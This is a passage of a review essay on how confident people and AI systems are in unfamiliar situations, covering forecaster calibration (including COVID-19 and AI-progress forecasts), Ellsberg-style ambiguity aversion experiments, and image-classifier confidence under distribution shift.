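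Kruger and Dunning expected their effect to have a limit of this kind. They suggest that people overestimate themselves only if they have enough knowledge or experience to think they can produce right answers. Most people know they can't translate Slovenian proverbs or rebuild an eight-cylinder engine. On such tasks, Kruger and Dunning write, people tend if anything to rate themselves below their peers. Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman (2022), in *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty*, replicated Kruger's earlier finding that people rate themselves below average at difficult abilities. But people can think they are worse than others and still be too sure of their answers, as the students in Moore and Healy's quizzes were.

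Kruger and Dunning acknowledge that their data don't test this limit directly. If they are right, people should doubt themselves in situations that resemble nothing they know, and be overconfident in new situations where an old rule seems to apply. The untrained students who diagnosed measles and meningitis too confidently fit this prediction, as do the beginners who started out unsure about the invented zombie diseases. To test it directly, researchers would give the same people both kinds of new task and ask them for the probability that each answer is right. They would also need a separate measure of skill at each task, or regression to the mean would make the results as hard to interpret as the original ones.

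## How sure were expert forecasters when events had no precedent?

Professional forecasters often state probabilities, so we can later check how often they were right. Their records show how confident people are outside the laboratory, sometimes in unprecedented situations. We also need their records from ordinary times to tell whether a crisis made them overconfident or they always were.

### Ordinary times

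For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting predictions from 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends. Events that the experts called impossible happened about 15% of the time, and events they called certain failed to happen about 25% of the time. They did about as well outside their specialty as within it, so knowing a subject did little to keep them from being overconfident about it.

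Tetlock later helped to run the Good Judgment Project, whose volunteers competed in a forecasting tournament held by a US intelligence research agency. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, describe the group's calibration as exceptionally high. The project's leaders credited training, teamwork and incentives. Recchia and colleagues also cite a study by Mandel and Barnes of more than 3,500 forecasts from real intelligence reports, which found that professional analysts were underconfident, perhaps because they had to answer for their mistakes.

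Economists have done less well. According to Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the Survey of Professional Forecasters asks them to divide 100% probability among ranges of outcomes, such as inflation of 0 to 1% or 1 to 2%. Sandy Campbell and Don Moore (2024) found that these forecasters were 53% confident in their forecasts on average but right only 23% of the time.

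That average doesn't show whether economists become less sure when the economy is harder to predict. Liberty Street Economics (2024) compared their stated uncertainty with the size of their errors. The two were similar on average and rose and fell together for forecasts less than a year ahead, but neither was true for longer forecasts.

The short-range result is some of the best evidence that confidence can fall far enough in practice. It is hard to reconcile with Campbell and Moore's figures, but one comparison counts right answers, which counts a near miss as just as wrong as a wild one, while the other measures the size of errors. The difference between short and long forecasts also makes sense. An economist forecasting the next six months can often see that a disturbance has begun, as participants could in the laboratory studies of changing sequences. To be unsure enough about the year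 after next, she has to allow for disturbances that haven't started.

### Finance chiefs and the stock market

Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, in *Managerial Miscalibration*, analyzed more than 13,300 stock market forecasts that company executives made over ten years. The executives gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the market's return, but the return fell within those ranges only 36% of the time.

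McGraw Hill's textbook note *Overconfident CFOs* reports that the executives' ranges were 14.5% wide on average, while the middle 80% of actual returns spanned 42.2%. If returns follow a bell curve, a correct 80% range extends 1.28 standard deviations on each side of the middle. The executives' average range, at 14.5/42.2 of that width, extends only 0.44 standard deviations and would contain the return 34% of the time. So nearly all of the misses occurred because the ranges were about a third as wide as they should have been.

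In *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020) studied 14,800 such forecasts and found that the executives were not consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic, but their ranges were far too narrow. Forecasts can be right on average and still be overconfident. Suppose someone predicts a return of 8% every year, give or take 5 points, and the market gains 30% one year and loses 14% the next. Her average is exactly right, but both returns fall far outside her range.

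When the market was highly uncertain, executives lowered the bottom of their ranges, but Ben-David and colleagues found that their calibration was worst at those times. The executives recognized the greater danger and became less confident, but not nearly enough. McGraw Hill notes that their ranges were also too narrow in calmer periods, so the 2008 financial crisis can't explain the whole problem.

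The executives also didn't fully correct themselves after a mistake. Boutros and colleagues, quoted in Benefits Canada, found that executives whose range missed the outcome widened their next one by about 7.5 percentage points but needed to widen it by another 23.1, so they made about a quarter of the necessary correction. Even those with the longest forecasting records never became well calibrated. Boutros and colleagues think executives begin with such strong beliefs about how much the market varies that one bad year barely changes those beliefs.

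### The first year of COVID-19

Before COVID-19, epidemiologists had studied pandemics, but none had lived through one that shut down so much of the world economy. Recchia and colleagues surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the British public in April 2020, when the country was in lockdown. The experts were mostly statisticians, mathematical modelers, clinicians and epidemiologists. Everyone made four predictions for the end of the year and gave a range for each that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

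The table shows each group's median prediction, followed by the share of people whose range contained the outcome. The "numerate public" are people who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test.

| | Estimated outcome | Experts | Numerate public | Whole public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 (36%) | 25,000 (16%) | 20,000 (10%) |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million (40%) | 800,000 (12%) | 250,000 (8%) |
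| Deaths per 1,000 infections worldwide | 4.55 | 10 (42%) | 30 (10%) | 50 (10%) |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections in the UK | 11.8 | 9.5 (57%) | 30 (27%) | 40 (20%) |

Most people underestimated deaths and infections, but members of the public also greatly overestimated how deadly each infection was. Their ranges were too narrow on all four questions. The experts were more accurate and better calibrated, but still much too sure.

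The pandemic was new to everyone, but its subject matter was least familiar to the public. Members of the public were still the most overconfident, even though people who had never thought about infection fatality rates could have given very wide ranges. This goes against the common view that novelty makes people less confident.

The survey's design may explain some of this. Participants gave a single best guess before a range, which tends to keep the range close to the guess. Some members of the public found the instructions hard to follow, although the numerate group did almost as badly. The experts volunteered through social media and had little incentive to think carefully, so the results may not apply to scientists advising the government. Recchia and colleagues doubt that another method would remove the difference between experts and the public.

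American specialists made similar mistakes about the very near future. McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed infectious-disease modelers 13 times between February and May 2020. Recchia and colleagues give the predictions that 18 of them made on March 16 and 17 for the number of cases the United States would report. The table shows their combined forecasts as ranges that should each have had an 80% chance of containing the count.

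| Date | 80% range | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|
| March 22 | 7,061 to 24,180 | 33,404 |
| March 29 | 10,500 to 81,500 | 139,061 |

The count for March 29 was above the highest figure that 15 of the 18 modelers had considered plausible. Forecasting was difficult partly because an epidemic can grow exponentially. In two weeks, cases grow about 25-fold if they double every three days and about 11-fold if they double every four days. A small uncertainty about the growth rate should therefore produce a very wide range of plausible counts.

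The modelers did better on deaths for the whole year. Their 80% range went up to 1.2 million and contained the official count of 379,705. In May, their new range of 118,000 to 1.2 million also contained it, as did the narrower range of 120,000 to 460,000 from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. So experts sometimes recognized how little they knew, at least when forecasting many months ahead.

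Published forecasts overestimated the severity of the 2014 Ebola outbreak, so COVID-19 forecasters weren't just repeating a habit of optimism about epidemics. Recchia and colleagues cite an analysis of those Ebola forecasts in which only 37% of predictions came within 50% of the actual number of deaths. Four of seven "best case" scenarios still had more deaths than occurred.

### Did firms become unsure enough in 2020?

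Some business surveys ask managers to give probabilities for different levels of their firm's future sales, which shows how unsure they are as well as what they expect. Altig and colleagues (2020), in *Economic Uncertainty Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found that American and British firms became much more uncertain about their sales in the spring of 2020.

This is a clear case of confidence falling in an unprecedented situation. But even a sharp rise in uncertainty can be too small, especially if managers were overconfident beforehand. Ben-David and colleagues found that executives who were overconfident about the stock market were similarly overconfident about their own firms. Suppose a manager's 80% ranges for sales are normally as narrow as the finance chiefs' ranges for the market, and she doubles their width in April 2020. If her sales were no harder to predict than before,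 the wider ranges would still contain the outcome only 62% of the time. Sales at most firms had surely become harder to predict, which would lower that figure.

To find out whether uncertainty rose enough, researchers need to compare the managers' ranges with what their firms sold. Ranges from January 2020 show whether managers allowed for a disaster that few people expected. Ranges from April are the fairer test of how people respond to novelty, because they show whether managers doubted themselves enough once they could see the disaster.

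Doubt can also outlast the event that caused it. In September 2024, households were still more uncertain about inflation than before the pandemic, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Can Professional Forecasters Predict Uncertain Times?* (2024). They may have learned sensibly from the inflation of 2021 and 2022, or overreacted to it.

### AI progress

Forecasters predicting AI progress could extrapolate trends, but no earlier technology was a close guide. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people made forecasts about risks to humanity and about technologies such as AI. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their predictions with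 the outcomes of the 38 questions settled by mid-2025.

The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved. The first three rows cover standard tests for language models.

| | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
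| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters earned that title largely by forecasting politics and world events well. If their good calibration had fully carried over to AI, they would have been less confident in their AI forecasts. AI was a particular weakness, since they were about as accurate as the subject experts across all 38 questions.

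Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. These medians show that the forecasters were too optimistic, but not that they were too sure. A forecaster who thought the cost could easily be $8 and one who was almost certain it would be $4.50 could both give a median of $4.50.

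Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts about AI progress, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who writes about AI, expected faster progress than most. In 2025 he predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, but it reached 94% by September of that year.

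The largest surprise was in mathematical research. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them in September 2026. The median looks decades too late, though it doesn't show how likely the researchers thought an early success was. Todd's own forecast is more informative because he gave a 7% probability of this happening by the end of 2027.

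Todd gave ranges for some of his other forecasts. By his count, three outcomes fell inside them and two fell outside, both because progress was faster than he predicted. Two of the three successes were still provisional when he wrote, because those forecasts were for the end of 2026. Even if he meant these as 90% ranges, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer out of five about 8% of the time, assuming independent outcomes. His score is therefore only weak evidence that his ranges were too narrow.

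His explanation of the errors is more useful. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would continue or progress would return to its older, slower trend, so he often predicted something in between. That can be a reasonable best guess, but it needs a range wide enough to include both outcomes. Suppose a test score will be 80% on the fast trend and 30% on the slow one, and both are equally likely. The average is 55%, but a forecaster who says "55%, give or take 10" will be wrong whichever trend holds.

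Forecasters underestimated some things about AI, but Todd and most others correctly expected that it would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Todd's prediction for AI companies' revenue may turn out to be too high.

### When forecasters change their minds

Two forecasting groups sharply revised their predictions in November 2026. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported that one of them, Sentinel, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Without the probabilities behind both dates, nobody can tell whether Sentinel was too sure of the 2031 date.

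*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes forecasts by the AI Futures Project, a research group known for the AI 2027 scenario. The group's forecasters estimated when there would be an AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give it up. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. Now they all think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

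The main reason was an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, that progress at the AI company Anthropic was about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the August post that accompanied those forecasts, that better models and evidence made them "somewhat more confident".

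This is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it seems. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3, so the outcome itself is uncertain. Also, if someone makes 25 well-calibrated forecasts of 4%, on average one of those events will happen.

The group had also made the opposite mistake. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The scenario described the course of events they thought most likely, rather than the midpoint of their expectations, so it could be too fast even if their probabilities were right.

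The direction of a forecaster's revisions can be evidence of how well she forecasts, even before anyone knows the outcome. If she can predict that next month's evidence will make her expect AI sooner, she should already expect it sooner. A good forecaster's revisions should therefore have no predictable direction. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought the group's forecasts forward in April, and the group brought them forward slightly in August and sharply in November. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time, so this pattern isn't suspicious yet.

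Forecasters can change a prediction without becoming less sure of it. But when something happens that was very unlikely under their model, that is a reason to doubt the model as well as to move the predicted date. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of their model's error and could not reach strong conclusions. If they don't know why it failed, they have reason to keep their new range of dates wide.

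Forecasts on Metaculus have changed even more. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in 2020 the median forecast for artificial general intelligence, under the site's definition, was 50 years away. By February 2026, forecasters gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, two years later than the date they had given a year earlier. We can't judge the 2020 forecast without knowing when the technology arrives and how likely forecasters thought such early dates were.

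### Many forecasts of one event

Experts forecasting the same event can all be wrong together, so their errors should not be counted as separate pieces of evidence. Suppose 100 experts all give the same perfectly calibrated 75% range for deaths in a pandemic. There is a 25% chance that the true number will fall outside the range and all 100 will be wrong. A newspaper could then report that no expert had foreseen the death toll, even though their confidence was right.

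Real experts don't give identical ranges, but they rely on much of the same data and many of the same assumptions. If the correlation between any two experts' hits or misses is *ρ* (rho), then *n* experts provide about as much information about their average calibration as

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 108 experts who gave usable ranges for British deaths would be worth about two. The four questions in that survey overlapped as well. Recchia and colleagues estimated infections by dividing deaths by the fatality rate, so an error about those two numbers would usually cause an error about the third.

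The same problem affects the AI questions. If the four results in the tournament had been independent, the chance of all four happening would be the product of their probabilities. For superforecasters this is

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003,

or about 1 in 32,000. It would be almost impossible to believe that their probabilities were right. But the same advances in language models helped with all four. If the results were so closely linked that the least likely one guaranteed the others, the chance would be 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. For the subject experts, it would be about 1 in 500 if the results were independent and 1 in 12 if they were linked in this way. The forecasts still look poor, but how poor depends heavily on how closely the results were related.

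The record of finance chiefs is better evidence, even though its 13,300 forecasts cover only about ten separate outcomes. Many executives were predicting the same market in the same year, and the record spans ten years. If everyone had given the same calibrated 80% range each year, they should have been right about eight times. They would have been right four times or fewer with a probability of only 0.6%, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation even with so few outcomes.

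Researchers would need many separate surprises in different fields to learn how confident forecasters are when events have no precedent. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a large enough record, with about one million settled questions from four forecasting platforms. Across the whole sample, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but this average hid forecasts that were consistently too high or too low in some highly consequential areas.

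The record would also have to cover many years. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* finds that they do not, and attributes the changes to shifts in the economy that nobody could foresee. A group that looks too cautious in one decade could therefore look reckless in the next. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year panel that repeatedly asks experts, superforecasters and the public for probabilities about AI. The panel will show whether these groups learn from surprises, but many of their errors will probably have the same cause because all the questions are about AI.

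There may never be enough outcomes to check forecasts of the most extreme events. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasters of threats to humanity's survival get feedback slowly and have few good substitutes for the long-run outcomes they care about.

Researchers would also need to decide which questions are unprecedented before they know the answers. Otherwise, they would tend to choose events that surprised everyone, such as the pandemic, and leave out new situations that turned out much as forecasters expected. This would make forecasters look overconfident about novel events even if they were perfectly calibrated. In a fair test, independent judges would rate each question's novelty in advance. Researchers would then compare forecasters' confidence and accuracy on more and less novel questions, counting all forecasts of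 the same event as one group.

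## Do people act more cautiously on unfamiliar ground?

People can act cautiously without being less confident, as when a driver brakes for an object despite being almost certain it is a plastic bag. Researchers test whether unfamiliarity itself makes people cautious by offering them bets that seem equally likely to win but that they understand to different degrees.

### Ellsberg's urns

The best-known example comes from the economist Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls. A second also contains 100 red and black balls, but the player doesn't know how many of each. She draws one ball and wins $100 if it is the right color.

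Within each urn, people usually don't mind which color they bet on. But most prefer to draw from the 50/50 urn whether red or black wins. No belief about the second urn can justify both choices. If a player avoids it when red wins because she thinks it contains fewer than 50 red balls, she must think it contains more than 50 black ones, so she should choose it when black wins.

Economists call this preference for known odds ambiguity aversion. Because of it, researchers can't always infer people's beliefs from their bets. The player may think red and black are equally likely in both urns and still avoid the second.

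Critics consider this a mistake, partly because a player who can choose her color can remove the ambiguity by tossing a coin to decide. If a share *r* of the balls is red, her chance of winning is ½*r* + ½(1 − *r*), which is 50% whatever the mixture. But the coin toss doesn't help if someone else chooses the winning color, because that person might know what is in the urn.

### Strong and weak subjects

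Heath and Tversky (1991) found in *Preference and Belief* that whether people would rather bet on their own judgment or on a lottery depends on how much they think they know. If they simply disliked unknown odds, they would always prefer the lottery, because people don't know exactly how likely their own judgment is to be right.

Heath and Tversky asked 23 students who felt knowledgeable about either football or politics, but not both, to predict football games and state results in the 1988 presidential election. The students also stated the probability that each prediction was right. They then ranked sets of three bets with the same stated chance of winning. For example, a student might rank a football prediction she was 70% sure of, a political prediction she was 70% sure of, and a lottery in which 70 of 100 chips won.

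| | Average rank (1 is best) | Share of bets that would have won |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction in strong subject | 1.64 | 60% |
| Lottery | 2.12 | 69% |
| Prediction in weak subject | 2.23 | 64% |

The students were therefore more cautious in their weak subject than their stated confidence warranted. This caution didn't help them, because they were more overconfident in their strong subject and so won least often on the bets they preferred most.

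In another experiment, Heath and Tversky had 68 students price bets instead of estimating probabilities. Each bet paid $15 if a statement was true. Some statements were about familiar things, such as the distance from New York to San Francisco, and others about unfamiliar ones, such as the distance from Beijing to Bangkok. For each distance, half of the students asked about it priced a bet that it was above a certain figure, and the other half priced a bet that it was below. One of the two bets had to pay out, so their average value was $7.50 whatever the students knew. On average, the students priced the familiar bets at $7.12 and the unfamiliar ones at $5.96. They priced a coin toss for the same prize at $7.

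Heath and Tversky's competence hypothesis is that people prefer to bet on their own judgment when they feel knowledgeable, and on chance when they don't. They think the main reason is credit and blame. A football fan can take credit for predicting the winner, and if she is wrong she can call the result an upset. Someone who knows nothing about football gets little credit for a lucky guess and looks ignorant if he loses.

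Experiments reviewed in Fox, Goedde-Menke and Tannenbaum's *Ambiguity Aversion and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) support this explanation. In them, people avoided unknown odds more when others were watching. The aversion shrank or disappeared when the observers didn't know which outcome the person wanted, and so couldn't tell whether she had chosen badly.

On this account, people are cautious when they feel ignorant, even if they aren't ignorant. The beginners whose confidence rose sharply after a few zombie cases would probably have acted more boldly too.

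### When no familiar option is in view

People may avoid an unfamiliar bet mainly when they compare it with a familiar one and notice how little they know. Craig Fox and Amos Tversky proposed this comparative ignorance hypothesis in 1995. *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Phenomenon* (Arlo-Costa and Helzner, 2005) describes one of their tests. Fox and Tversky asked 141 Stanford students how much they would pay for a chance to win $100 by drawing the right color of poker chip from a bag. One bag held 50 red and 50 black chips, and the other held an unknown mixture.

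| | Average price, 50/50 bag | Average price, unknown bag |
|---|---|---|
| Students who priced both bags | $24.34 | $14.85 |
| Students who priced only one | $17.94 | $18.42 |

The students who considered both bags offered much more for the known one. Those who considered only one offered about the same for either.

Koundouri, Pittis and colleagues, in *Comparative Ignorance as an Explanation of Ambiguity Aversion and Ellsberg Choices*, call comparative ignorance the leading psychological explanation of ambiguity aversion, but tests of it have had mixed results. In Chow and Sarin's *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Paradox* (2001), the aversion was weaker when people judged the bets separately, but it didn't disappear. Dolan and Jones's *Explaining attitudes towards ambiguity* found no support for the hypothesis among 93 people, while *Ambiguity in Individual Choice and Market Environments*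 reports support for it in an experimental market.

Arlo-Costa and Helzner's own results conflict with it most sharply. They asked 97 students to price draws worth $55 and compared each student's first price, given before another bag was mentioned. In one version, students offered an average of $15.33 for the known bag and $5.42 for the unknown one. In the other, they offered $13.65 and $6.40. But Arlo-Costa and Helzner assigned whole classes to each bag rather than individual students, so differences between the classes may explain some of the gap.

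Fox and Tversky's reply to such results is that someone who sees only the unknown bag may think of a 50/50 bag on her own. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to disprove. Overall, the evidence suggests that a comparison makes people more cautious, though some are cautious without one.

When people are cautious because they dislike unknown odds, their caution depends on noticing their own ignorance. Outside the laboratory, unfamiliar options often come up alone, which can make that ignorance easier to miss. An investor who sees a foreign fund listed beside a domestic one will probably notice how little she knows about the foreign one. If a friend recommends only the foreign fund, she may not think about what she doesn't know. A driver on black ice won't slow down, even if she dislikes unknown odds, because she thinks she knows the road.

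People's caution also depends on whether anyone else could know the answer. Heath and Tversky offered 184 people a $5 prize for correctly guessing either whether a random stock would rise or fall tomorrow or whether it had risen or fallen yesterday. They had no more information about one day than the other, but 67% preferred to bet on tomorrow. Chen, in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, points out that in typical urn experiments other people know the mixture that is hidden from participants. When he changed the experiment so that nobody knew it, people preferred the unknown bet.

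Fox and colleagues conclude that people dislike betting when they don't know something that can be known, but mind betting on pure chance much less. If so, people may be less cautious in unprecedented situations than in unfamiliar ones. A new beekeeper knows that other people understand bees and might blame her for not asking them. In the first weeks of a new disease, nobody has the answers, so a wrong guess is less embarrassing. This is a conjecture, because the experiments used small prizes, and people may behave differently when their health is at stake.

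### Betting on oneself

When people are unsure of their own ability, they often act more boldly than they believe they should. In *Unpacking Overconfident Behavior When Betting on Oneself*, Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Gutierrez (2024) measured beliefs and boldness separately in 58 students who had taken a reasoning test.

The researchers first looked for the score that divided each student's expectations in half. If a student would be equally happy to win a prize for scoring below 40% or for scoring 40% or more, she presumably considers the two equally likely. They then looked for the known chance of winning that she valued as much as a bet on scoring at least 40%. For one student this was about 62%, so she bet as if her chance were 12 points higher than the 50% she believed it to be. If students disliked betting on a low score, the method would overstate how likely they thought a high score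 was, and the true gap would be larger.

The students were underconfident, getting 55.4% of the questions right on average but expecting only 50.1%. Because they bet boldly, their bets implied that they expected 54.7%, so an observer who saw only the bets would have thought they judged themselves almost perfectly. In Workplace Insight's *People overestimate their ability to handle unknown situations* (2024), Abdellaoui similarly says that a student who hasn't studied may expect to do badly in an exam but take it anyway. The article's headline is misleading, since the students who bet underestimated their scores.

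In a second experiment, 289 people took either an easy or a hard test. The table shows the known chance of winning that they valued as much as a bet on their own score.

| Chance they thought they had | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 42% |
| 50% | 62% | 55% |
| 75% | 69% | 65% |

The middle row is the most informative, because random errors tend to raise low figures and lower high ones. People were less eager to bet on themselves after the hard test, but they still weren't generally averse to doing so. When Abdellaoui and colleagues offered the same people a 50% bet on an urn with an unknown mixture, about 61% preferred known odds.

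Caution did not make up for overconfidence on the hard test. People expected to get 42% of the questions right but got 21%, and they bet no more cautiously than their expectations implied. The questions were hard rather than unfamiliar, but someone who overestimates her ability at a new task may be just as willing to act on that estimate.

Unknown odds can still discourage people from betting on their own skill. Klein, Moore and colleagues (2010) found that people preferred a lottery with known odds to a bet on their ability when the uncertainty in that bet came from chance rather than self-doubt. Feeling competent and knowing the odds had separate effects on their choices.

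### Confident talk and cautious action

Dawson and de Meza reanalyzed test scores and found that the most able people were the most overconfident. They think evolution paired overconfidence with caution. The biologist Robert Trivers had argued that people deceive themselves because sincere boasts are more convincing, but it isn't clear why anyone would believe boasts if everyone exaggerates.

Dawson and de Meza argue in *Why overconfidence so often leads to success in life* that others can treat confidence as a sign of ability even when they know it is inflated, because overconfidence harms able people less. They compare overconfidence to a peacock's tail, which only a healthy bird can carry safely.

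Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, limits the damage. People have to display their confidence to impress others, but they can keep their caution to themselves. If a woman weighs losses twice as heavily as gains and thinks her chance of winning is *p*, she will risk $1 only if she could win more than

2(1 − *p*)/*p* dollars.

Suppose her true chance is 50%, so she should accept any bet that pays more than $1. If she believes it is 67%, she does this, because her two biases cancel out. If she correctly believes it is 50%, she demands $2 and turns down good bets. If she believes it is 80%, she accepts bets that pay just over 50 cents and loses an average of almost 25 cents on each.

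Dawson and de Meza argue that loss aversion offsets overconfidence only roughly, because people can't adjust it precisely to every situation. People would then be poorly protected on new tasks that make them unusually overconfident. The theory therefore explains why people might be cautious in general, but gives no reason to expect the right amount of extra caution when something is new.

The main evidence for the theory is the reanalysis, together with evidence that people dislike losses more than they should. In a statement from the University of Bath, Dawson says the theory also explains why men tend to be more overconfident than women, but upbringing could explain that too. Overconfidence and loss aversion could also both be common without having evolved together.

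The theory would fail if less able people were generally more overconfident, because confidence would then be a poor sign of ability. Feld and colleagues found this pattern among economics students. The theory would also fail if overconfidence harmed able people as much as everyone else, or if people could easily see each other's caution, because a boast is less impressive from someone who refuses to bet on it.

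The betting experiments described above can't settle this question, because players could win a prize but not lose their own money. Researchers could repeat them with real losses to see whether people who bet boldly on themselves become more cautious.

### Do people assume the worst?

Dearnaley claimed on LessWrong that people assume an outcome they can't foresee is probably bad. Ellsberg's players behave as if they assume this. A player might think the second urn holds between 30 and 70 red balls, and judge each bet by the worst possibility. She would then act as if she had a 30% chance of winning whichever color she bet on, so she would prefer the 50/50 urn both times.

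A bet on two balls can separate this pessimism from a simple dislike of not knowing. The player draws a ball from the unknown urn, puts it back, draws again, and wins if the colors match. If a share *r* of the balls is red, her chance of winning is

*r*² + (1 − *r*)² = ½ + 2(*r* − ½)²,

which is never below 50%. Even someone who assumes the worst should prefer this to a known 49% chance.

*A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox* (2023) reports that 55% of a representative sample of 708 Americans preferred a bet with known odds to one whose odds were unknown but always better. Misunderstanding was not the main reason. This supports Dearnaley's observation that people dislike gambling with the unknown, but not his explanation, since these people avoided the unknown bet even though its worst case was better than the known bet.

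The dislike of unknown odds also tends to disappear when winning is unlikely. In some bets in Abdellaoui and colleagues' urn task, only one of four colors won, and 59% of people valued such a bet more than a known 25% chance of winning. Many unfamiliar ventures are also unlikely to succeed, so people may find them more attractive than Dearnaley suggests.

Business provides some of the clearest counterexamples. People start companies in markets where they have never worked, and Abdellaoui and colleagues cite research by Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo that links overconfidence to the failure of new businesses. *Overconfidence in Labor Markets* (2022) reports Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate's finding that overconfident chief executives were 65% more likely to complete mergers and overpaid for the companies they bought. But Malmendier and Tate classified executives as overconfident if they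 persistently failed to reduce their personal exposure to their own firm's risks. Some of these executives may have liked betting on themselves without overrating their firms.

A failed business doesn't prove that its founder misjudged the odds, either. A venture with a 20% chance of returning ten times the money invested can be worth starting, even though it will probably fail. For every founder, there may also be many people who considered the same market and stayed out. Still, anyone who assumed the worst about unfamiliar markets would rarely enter one.

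Dearnaley also says people may look for a safe way to find out more. These experiments can't test that, because players had to accept or refuse each bet without looking inside the urn. A driver who brakes gains time to see what the object is, so people may be more cautious on the road than their choices between urns suggest.

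## Do AI systems become less confident on unfamiliar inputs?

AI systems usually become less confident when their inputs differ from their training data, but their accuracy often falls much more than their confidence does. Davey's imagined object detector, by contrast, was just as confident on a rainy night as on a clear day. The evidence on real systems is clearest for image classifiers, because researchers can control exactly which images a classifier is trained on. Tests of language models mostly use hard questions, which aren't necessarily unfamiliar.

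### Ways to read a model's confidence

An image classifier computes a score for each possible label, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. If the scores are *z*₁ to *z*K, the probability of label *i* is

e^(*z*i) / (e^(*z*₁) + … + e^(*z*K)).

A language model does the same for the next word or part of a word. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can use the probability of the letter it picks as its confidence. This works less well for longer answers, because the probabilities also depend on the wording. A model might give a high probability to Canberra being the capital of Australia, but split that probability evenly between answers that start with "Canberra" and answers that start with "The capital".

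Another method is to ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. In one example from *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model seven reworded versions of a math problem. It chose the correct option twice and the same wrong one three times, and gave no usable answer to the other two versions. Only 4 of the 21 pairs of answers matched (19%), even though the model had solved the original version.

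Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works with any chatbot, but the number is generated text and may not match the probabilities the model assigned to its answer.

These measures can give different results. Bao and colleagues rated the difficulty of competition math problems by how many other models failed them, then compared each measure with those ratings. Disagreement among a model's answers to reworded versions of a problem had correlations of 0.53 and 0.56 with difficulty on two sets of problems. The correlations for the model's average uncertainty about its next word were only 0.24 and 0.26, perhaps because many of the words in a solution are matters of style.

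### Unseen ages and breeds

Li and Hoiem (2018), in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, tested image classifiers on kinds of image left out of the training data. One classifier learned to tell men from women using faces of people aged 18 to 59, and was tested on children and older people. Another learned to tell cats from dogs and was tested on eight new breeds. A third learned to sort animals into four broad groups, such as birds and fish, and was tested on new kinds of animal from the same groups.

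In this simple case of distribution shift, the images changed, but the correct label was always one the classifier had learned. The table shows each classifier's results on familiar images first, then on unfamiliar ones.

| | Accuracy | Average confidence | Errors among answers with at least 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man or woman | 97% → 85% | 99% → 96% | 0.5% → 6.0% |
| Cat or dog | 98% → 90% | 99% → 98% | 0.4% → 5.3% |
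| Group of animal | 90% → 71% | 94% → 90% | 1.3% → 8.7% |

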